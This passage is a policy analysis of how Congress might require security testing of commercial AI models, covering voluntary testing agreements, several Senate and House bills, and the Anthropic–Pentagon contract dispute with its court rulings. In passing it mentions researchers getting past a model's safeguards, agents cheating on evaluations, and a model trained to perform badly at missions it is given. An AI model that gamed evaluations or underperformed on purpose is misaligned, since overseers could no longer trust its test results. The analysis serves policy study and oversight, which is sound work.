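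A sponsor can also write a bill so that a study's findings trigger a rule without a second law. Section 1078 of the FY2025 act ordered the Pentagon to study ground robots made by certain foreign companies and banned it from buying them if the study found a national security threat. A bill could do the same for AI, for example by barring the Pentagon from using a model that failed a security assessment. But the trigger would make the study more controversial, and the Pentagon would be judging evidence that could restrict its own choices.

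### Whether the reports arrive

Pentagon reports are late often enough that Congress has started penalizing the delays. The FY2026 act held back a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until the Pentagon delivered several overdue reports, along with videos of military strikes on suspected drug boats. It also limited money for a military communications project until the Pentagon explained how it would measure progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee's FY2027 bill again restricts officials' travel until they meet certain goals, according to Field.

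These penalties show that lawmakers are frustrated, but not what share of reports is late. It is also hard to tell whether the Pentagon has met its deadlines under the AI provisions. At least eight of those deadlines passed between March and August 2026, including the ones for setting up the steering committee and the assessment team. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* lists another, August 31, for a report on AI threats and cybersecurity.

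Most of this information goes only to congressional committees. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the steering committee by June 30, three months after the deadline for creating it. The Pentagon might still have met the deadline, since the act doesn't require an announcement.

Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such attention from one member may matter more than the deadlines in sections 347, 1533 and 1535, because those sections set no penalty for missing them.

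The steering committee's report should be easier to check, because the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The report is due four weeks after the current Congress ends, so the first defense act it can influence is the one for FY2028, unless the new Congress has to start the FY2027 bill again.

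## Whether Congress can require security testing of commercial AI models

Security testing looks more like defense work than other safety rules do, because most of the people with the classified knowledge it requires work for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories. The armed services committees could order those experts to run tests without another committee's help.

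Requiring a private company to submit its model for testing before selling it is commercial regulation, even if the test is about nuclear weapons. Congress almost certainly has the power to do this, just as it requires drug companies to submit trial data. It is less clear which bill could include the requirement.

### What a security test measures

A security test measures how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or attack a computer system. Suppose 10 out of 100 biology graduates could write a workable plan for making a dangerous pathogen using only textbooks and a search engine, and 40 could do it with the model. The model would have made a large difference. If 38 could already do it without the model, the same score of 40 would be much less worrying.

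Testers can run the model with its safeguards off to see what it can do, and with them on to see how hard they are to get around. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The Amazon researchers whose report led Commerce to act against Anthropic in June had found a way past the safeguards.

Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are the easiest to score. Testers can give the model a copy of a real program and see whether it breaks in, and they don't need a security clearance to recognize a successful break-in. Tests of nuclear weapons knowledge are the hardest to score, because American law treats weapon-design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone, so a developer's uncleared engineers can't have the correct answers. The developer therefore can't run the most informative of these tests by itself, and it might learn that its model failed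 without learning exactly why.

### Who tests models now

CAISI, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, is the industry's main contact for testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models such as GLM-5.2, which it could test without an agreement because the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights in June.

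CAISI relies on other agencies for secret knowledge. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which started in November 2024. The first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

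CAISI's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so most of the best-known American developers are now covered. But if CAISI found that one of their models was very good at helping people make nerve agents, it could only tell the company and the rest of the government, because it has no power to stop a release.

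President Trump's order of June 2 added a separate process led by the NSA. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. If it counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

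An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. The administration cut the period after industry representatives argued that it would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Companies would presumably object more to 90 days required by law than to 90 days they were free to refuse.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice, and warns that the voluntary steps could become mandatory in practice. The choice also affects which congressional committees have jurisdiction. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and answers to the armed services and intelligence committees, while CAISI's work falls to House Science and Senate Commerce. A sponsor seeking to write the NSA's benchmark into law could therefore make a good case for using a defense or intelligence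 bill, as long as participation stayed voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in the voluntary system: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was very good at biology but useless for hacking.

Outsiders can't check how large the gaps are. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to hide test questions about weapons, but they don't explain why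 the starting date is secret. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for strengthening the order so that people could rely on "verifiable evidence" about AI rather than on faith in institutions.

CAISI's independence is also in question. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Political influence over a voluntary test can damage trust in the results. If companies had to pass the test before selling their products,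 it would also let a president delay the products of a company he disliked.

Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance under its framework, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this the preclearance system the order had disclaimed, with even less process. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Release would then have depended on the government's readiness as well as the model's behavior. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

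The order against Anthropic weakens the argument that leaving testing voluntary protects companies from government control. Without a testing law, officials worried about a model can still act under a law written for another purpose, and the company then has no published standard to meet.

### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers share test results. The act lets the president collect information about whether American industry can meet national defense needs. Under Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models did in safety tests. The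 threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

For most private developers, the Defense Production Act part of the order was a duty to report, although the law firm Linklaters describes the order as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". It didn't require official approval before a release, and a company that had done very little testing would have had little to report. The act's penalties for refusing to provide information are a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might concern an executive more.

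In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No court had decided whether a law about industrial production covered AI safety tests.

A president can use the Defense Production Act to compel information from developers quickly, without a vote in Congress, and the next president can end the requirement just as quickly. The order also had unusual overseers, because the House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees handle the act, rather than the armed services or commerce committees.

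A sponsor could therefore use the act's renewal, an option that gets little attention. The House already added French Hill's renewal to its FY2027 defense bill, so the final bill could leave a future president able to demand the same reports even if it never mentions AI. Congress could also add a sentence to the renewal confirming that the power covers AI test results. The sponsor would mainly need the agreement of Hill and Tim Scott, who chair the two committees, although Brett Guthrie could still argue that Energy and Commerce should have a say. The added sentence would settle the legal doubt about reporting, but it wouldn't require any testing.

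### A bill with the power to block a release

The U.S. Senate bill known as S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required tests and let the government block a release. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 19, 2024, with four cosponsors. It covered models that met all of these conditions:

- the developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model
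- the model was general-purpose, or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking
- people in the United States could use it.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million and an under secretary who had national security experience. The office could have hired and paid up to 50 staff outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for experts. Eight agencies, including the NSA and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

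The office would have designed the test, but the developer would have run it. The developer would then have sent the office the results and written notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could have reviewed the results for up to 90 days by comparing what people can do with and without the model. It could have prohibited the release if it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the secretary of commerce, and each could also have taken 90 days.

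Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Breaking the bill's other rules, such as its security standards for model weights, could cost up to $1 million a day.

The text required the test and the notice, and it banned releasing a model the office had already prohibited, but it didn't clearly make a developer wait while the office reviewed the results. Commerce could have set a timetable by regulation. Without one, a company might have argued that it could release the model the day after sending its notice, and a prohibition issued after the weights were online would have come too late.

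The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. It lapsed 15 days later, when that Congress ended, so the lack of action is very weak evidence of what senators thought of it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a program with more intrusive tests but a weaker final power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, if asked, hand over the model's code, weights and training data.

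The program would offer classified tests and have attackers as skilled as real criminals or spies try to get around a model's safeguards. It would also look at loss of control, deception, and threats to jobs and civil liberties. S. 5616, by contrast, barred its office from requiring tests for anything beyond weapons and cyber risks.

A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. Most bills that propose daily fines set a maximum instead. The bill sets no passing score, so a company that had joined the program and supplied what the department asked for could release a model that had performed very badly in testing. The department would send the company a report on the risks and use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules, which could include licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

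*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the bill as a way to get "real transparency", which is a fair description. The bill would produce much better information than CAISI's agreements do, but it would not create a veto.

Companies would probably object most to giving up their weights and training data. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) and held that Congress could make a pesticide company submit trade secrets in return for permission to sell, provided the company knew beforehand how the government might use them. That precedent helps the bill legally, but keeping several companies' most valuable files in one government program would still make the program an attractive target for foreign spies.

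The bill would assign the testing to the Energy Department, whose weapons laboratories the armed services committees oversee, and it calls for classified tests. The Senate still referred it to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee rather than Armed Services, probably because it would impose a duty on companies. It had not advanced by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

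### Reporting without a duty to test

Nathaniel Moran's incident reporting bill, H.R. 9477, would require less. The secretary of commerce would decide which models and developers pose significant risks. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events or dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report some near misses, such as a dangerous failure that did no harm only because the user had no bad intentions. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

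The bill doesn't require a developer to look for anything it would have to report. The seven-day reporting period starts when the company "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has something to report, so a company that tests for pathogen risks could have to file a report that it would have avoided by not testing. To reduce that problem, the bill would stop governments from using a report to regulate the company that sent it or to bring most enforcement actions against it, though they could still use the information to prevent harm. These protections make reporting less risky for the company, but not testing would still carry less risk.

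Moran introduced the bill on June 25, 2026, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup. Under the bill, the secretary would send reports to party leaders and to the chairs of committees including Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and both intelligence committees. The armed services committees aren't on the list, which would be awkward if a sponsor tried to add the bill to a defense act.

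Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and finds that it could help a beginner make a pathogen. Under Moran's bill, a developer designated by Commerce would have to report this by March 8 but could still release the model. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer could release the model even if the Energy Department tested it and confirmed the danger. Of these bills, only S. 5616 would let an official block the release, and that decision might come as late as the end of May.

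Senators on the Commerce Committee have also proposed keeping CAISI's work voluntary. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and two others, would write the center into law but have it assess models using public or "voluntarily provided" information. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Even if a testing bill is sent to the commerce committees, they may not support making the tests mandatory.

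### Testing in this year's defense bills

The testing provisions in the FY2027 defense bills, such as the Senate committee's section on biosecurity, mostly concern AI that the Pentagon uses. None would require a developer to submit a model for testing if it sells that model only to the public.

A sponsor who wants the government to test those models too must choose among four basic designs, and the choice largely determines which committees get involved.

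| Design | Who must take part | Authority needed | Committees | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests | Nobody | None beyond existing agreements and the June 2026 order | House Science and Senate Commerce for CAISI; armed services and intelligence for the NSA | The most careless developer can stay out | Several leading developers already take part, and more can join without a new law |
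| Tests as a contract condition | Developers that sell to the Pentagon | Purchasing rules, which Congress can order the Pentagon to write | Armed services | A developer can give up the contract, or submit only the military's version | The contract can name the commercial version too, and most leading developers want the work |
| Mandatory tests, results reported | Every developer above a threshold | A new law with penalties | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce, and Science if CAISI runs the tests | A developer can release a model that did badly | Officials would know about the danger and could prepare hospitals or software companies |
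| Mandatory tests, power to block release | Every developer above a threshold | A new law with a standard for refusal, a way to appeal and penalties | The same, and possibly Judiciary if the law creates crimes | Officials could delay safe models or punish a disfavored company | Deadlines, written reasons and court review would limit abuse |

Requiring testing through Pentagon contracts is good enough for a defense bill, since it can go through the armed services committees alone. It works less well as a safety policy, because the developer that most needs testing may not sell to the Pentagon.

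A law that requires tests but doesn't let the government veto a release might not last long as a compromise. If the Energy Department told the White House that a company was about to release a model that could design a nerve agent, officials would probably look for a power they already had, as Commerce did in June, rather than wait for Congress to pass another law. A reporting law may therefore need at least a narrow emergency power alongside it, with a hearing and a time limit.

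A veto needs a standard that a company can understand in advance, and nobody has written a very good one. S. 5616 let the office decide when a risk was "insufficiently mitigated". The FRONTIER Act's outside auditors would weigh benefits against catastrophic risks, a standard that isn't much easier to understand in advance. Classified tests add another problem, because a company can't effectively challenge a result that its lawyers and engineers aren't allowed to see. Lawyers with security clearances and a judge who could read the evidence in private would help, and other national security cases already use both.

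Tests can also miss security flaws. NIST lists a CAISI research post about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, which could make test scores misleading. Government approval might then give customers more confidence than the evidence supports. This is a reason to repeat tests after release and to avoid calling a tested model "safe", but not a very strong reason to leave models untested.

### Amodei's proposal

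In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would go further than all of these bills. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The government could block risky *training*, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

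The important difference is timing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a company as soon as it took steps to start a training run, and S. 5616 would have set standards for reducing risks during training. But the ban in each bill applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. A company could use a dangerous model for its own research for months without triggering the ban. Amodei's waiting period and embedded evaluators would cover some of that time. But the evaluators would also see unreleased products and business plans, and officials would have to judge a training run before anyone knew exactly what the finished model could do.

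Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser who fought state AI laws in 2025, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He has a point in that a rich company can afford tests and delays that would ruin a small one. But a high threshold would exempt most small companies, and the plan would limit Anthropic's training too. The accusation would be stronger if the law let established developers choose the testers or write the standard.

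Amodei's plan would need a direct duty on companies, which is even further from the armed services committees' usual work than a test before release. A defense bill could still prepare for the plan by having the NSA and the weapons laboratories test models that developers submit voluntarily. The government would then have working tests and staff with the right clearances if the commerce committees later made submission compulsory.

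Jack Reed would be well placed to try this. He is one of the four leaders settling the final text of this year's defense bill, and he cosponsored S. 5616 when he chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. But that bill put the testing office in the Commerce Department and imposed duties on private companies, so it went to another committee.

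## How far Pentagon contract terms reach into a developer's commercial business

A developer can keep its military products separate from its commercial ones, so the Pentagon's contract terms don't have to reach everything it builds. If developers did apply those terms to all their products, the Pentagon's buying power could replace a good deal of regulation. But in the biggest dispute so far, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer limits on AI.

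### How a contract term could spread

A developer might apply the Pentagon's security terms to its commercial models too if one security system is cheaper than two. Suppose a contract let no more than 50 employees copy the weights of any model the Pentagon bought. If the developer trained its military and commercial models on the same servers with the same staff, it would probably restrict access to both. But if the clause covered only the copy on the Pentagon's own network, the developer could comply there without changing anything else.

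A developer can keep its government and commercial models separate, as Anthropic does. It has supplied national security agencies with separate models, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon is also starting to use "military-tuned" versions of frontier models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

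A certification could reach further if it covered the whole company. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. But most security certifications are narrower. The government's FedRAMP program approves individual cloud services, and CMMC lets contractors limit the assessment to the systems that handle military information, so a company can pass by securing only part of its operations.

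Contract terms can also reach a developer through the Pentagon's other suppliers. Anthropic sold Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and the Pentagon could require such a company to pass a reporting rule down to the developer. The Pentagon could also set security standards for the data centers that host the model. Other customers would benefit if their work ran in the same data centers, though large cloud companies often run government work in separate ones.

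The last route is exclusion, because a company willing to forgo a $200 million contract may still care about losing every federal agency and defense contractor as a customer.

### What the contracts are worth

The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI paid for prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Biddle published that wording in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) after The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The prototypes ranged from logistics to "warfighting" and became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

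Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so a generous estimate for each company is $100 million a year. This assumes that all four agreements ran that long and that the Pentagon spent every dollar.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | More than $20 billion | Less than 0.5% |
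| Google (Alphabet) | More than $400 billion | Less than 0.03% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | At least $15 billion | Less than 0.7% |

The revenue figures vary in quality. Anthropic's is four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as $16.8 billion. OpenAI's is the annual rate the company gave for the end of 2025, and Alphabet's is for all of 2025, so both probably understate current revenue. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has many other businesses, and its figure is only a minimum, based on the roughly $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay it for computing power, according to The State of AI.

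At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million, the contract's ceiling, in about 26 hours. The contract mattered only slightly more to its business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary, puts the company's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.8 billion, so the ceiling then equaled a little under four days of revenue.

Anthropic told the California court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2 billion to $5 billion, the loss would be 20 to 50 times the yearly value of its Pentagon contract. It would also be 4 to 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the year, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. At the first quarter's rate of sales, the same loss would have been 10 to 26 percent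 of a year's revenue.

The government didn't rebut Anthropic's estimate, though a company fighting a ban has reason to give a high one. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters despite the ban. But a judge suspended the widest parts of the ban within a month, so this growth doesn't prove that exclusion does little financial harm. The company's October share filing still listed its conflict with the administration among the risks to investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

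Other developers have more Pentagon business to lose. In April 2025 the Space Force chose SpaceX for 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion, almost 30 times the maximum value of xAI's AI contract. Threatening to take away those launches would put pressure on SpaceX, but the Pentagon needs its satellites in orbit and would hurt itself by following through.

### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

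In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

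Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The California judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

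Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude even in its civilian business.

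OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that day. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

### Why the two sides disagreed

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei said the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

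Pentagon officials replied that a supplier's terms shouldn't restrict the military more than the law does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

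The Pentagon's strongest argument was that a developer that disapproved of a mission could in theory train the next version of its model to perform badly at it, since nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model works. Anthropic answered that it can't alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. In court the government stopped relying on its earlier claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

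The Pentagon's argument is a reasonable basis for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Michael's email to Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, began as a provision of the FY2011 defense act and lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under that law separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

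| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Early ruling | Suspended all three on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Largely for Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252 and that no statute authorized Hegseth to order contractors to boycott it. She didn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

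The appeals court had already hinted at its view in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order, in which the judges traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. They weighed the active war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and declined to suspend the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

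In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling doesn't revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

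On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

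The two rulings leave the Pentagon with strong control over its own systems and much less over the rest of a supplier's business. Congress could expand that control by statute. Judge Lin objected to the boycott partly because no statute authorized it, and section 889 of the FY2019 defense act already covers equipment that contractors use in unrelated work. An official who used such a statute to punish a company's speech would still face the same First Amendment problem.

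Shutting a developer out of the wider federal market is also harder than Trump's post suggested. The 2018 law allows formal exclusion orders that apply to more than one department, but as of the spring, the government had issued none against Anthropic, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, so the government evidently wanted the company's technology enough to weaken its own threat.

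### Buying power used to loosen safeguards

In May the Pentagon reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", Vincent reported. That phrase is close to the clause Anthropic had rejected, but it doesn't prove that all eight companies gave up every safeguard. The public can't easily check whether they did. By September The Intercept had received only OpenAI's contract covering classified use and was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies it had asked about.

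Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that a powerful customer will make AI developers more careful. The Pentagon wanted secure models, but it also wanted models that would do whatever it lawfully asked, and a contract clause requiring that can remove a limit the developer considers necessary for safety. If Congress simply gives the Pentagon more power over its AI suppliers, the current leadership could use that power against the kind of safeguards that supporters of AI regulation want.

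Congress can change what an "any lawful use" clause permits without rewriting any contract, by changing the law. If the Senate committee's text on autonomous weapons passed, the clause would not cover uses of AI that violated it. The Center for American Progress also wants guardrails like these, and the defense act is clearly the right bill for them. But they would bind the military and wouldn't require a developer to test a commercial chatbot.

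Anthropic also gave up its contract, and risked a much larger loss, to keep two limits. Another developer could do the same to avoid a strict safety term, and would have good reason to if complying cost more than the contract was worth. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar punishment without any prior findings or process. If companies think a Pentagon contract exposes them to that, some may decide not to sell to the military at all, and the Pentagon would lose whatever influence it had over them.

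### Did earlier contract rules change commercial practice?

Some federal contract terms have reached into contractors' commercial business, especially when they covered the whole company. From 1965 until Trump revoked it in January 2025, an executive order required federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring, including for jobs unrelated to their government work. The economist Conrad Miller found in 2017 that five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees was 0.8 percentage points higher on average. The share kept growing even after the rule stopped covering the workplace, which Miller attributed partly to better methods of screening applicants. An AI developer that had built a system for controlling access to its weights might likewise keep it after the contract ended.

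Purchasing rules can also affect companies that never sell to the government. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel reported in 2014 that in California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, private builders also adopted the standard more often, and local suppliers invested in the skills needed to meet it. Pentagon demand for AI security audits could similarly create a supply of experienced auditors. But private customers would still have to want the audits, and a bank that uses a developer's model has less to gain from protecting the model's weights than a building's owner has from lower energy bills.

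Cybersecurity is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Many defense contractors keep military information in a separate part of their network so that the Pentagon's rules apply to as few computers as possible. Amazon and Microsoft run separate government clouds. Google instead obtained federal approval for much of its ordinary commercial cloud, so some private customers share infrastructure that meets a federal standard. Government security rules can therefore stay confined to government work or reach commercial customers, but these examples don't show how often either happens or whether it reduces break-ins.

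A clause that applies to "all frontier models the contractor develops" would affect more of a developer's commercial business than a strict clause about "the delivered model". It would also cost the developer more, and the contract would bring in only about $100 million a year to offset that cost.

### Developers and models outside the contracts

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that Pentagon contract terms can't bind, because the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company in March. If Congress passed the Banks–Gillibrand bill, which covers companies with large Pentagon AI deals, Anthropic would probably be exempt from the Pentagon's reporting system, even though it trains some of the most capable models in the world.

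Models that a developer keeps for its own research are also hard to regulate by contract, because a term about delivered products wouldn't cover them. Gillibrand's June bill would cover a contractor's internal models, but the Pentagon would depend on the developer to disclose that they exist.

Pentagon contract terms have the least effect on open-weight models from other countries. The Chinese company Z.ai has no Pentagon contract that Congress could amend. The Pentagon can refuse to use its model GLM-5.2, as it must already refuse DeepSeek, but an American hospital or a criminal can still download the weights and run the model. Pentagon terms could at most affect American companies that publish weights. NVIDIA, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, releases open models of its own. A contract could require it to test those models before publication, but couldn't control what other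 people did with them afterward.

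## How national-security framing changes what AI rules cover

Critics of the security approach expect rules in a defense bill to deal with spies and weapons and to leave out most of the other ways AI can hurt people. For example, a Pentagon contract term about stolen model weights does not help a job applicant whom an AI hiring tool rejects because of her age.

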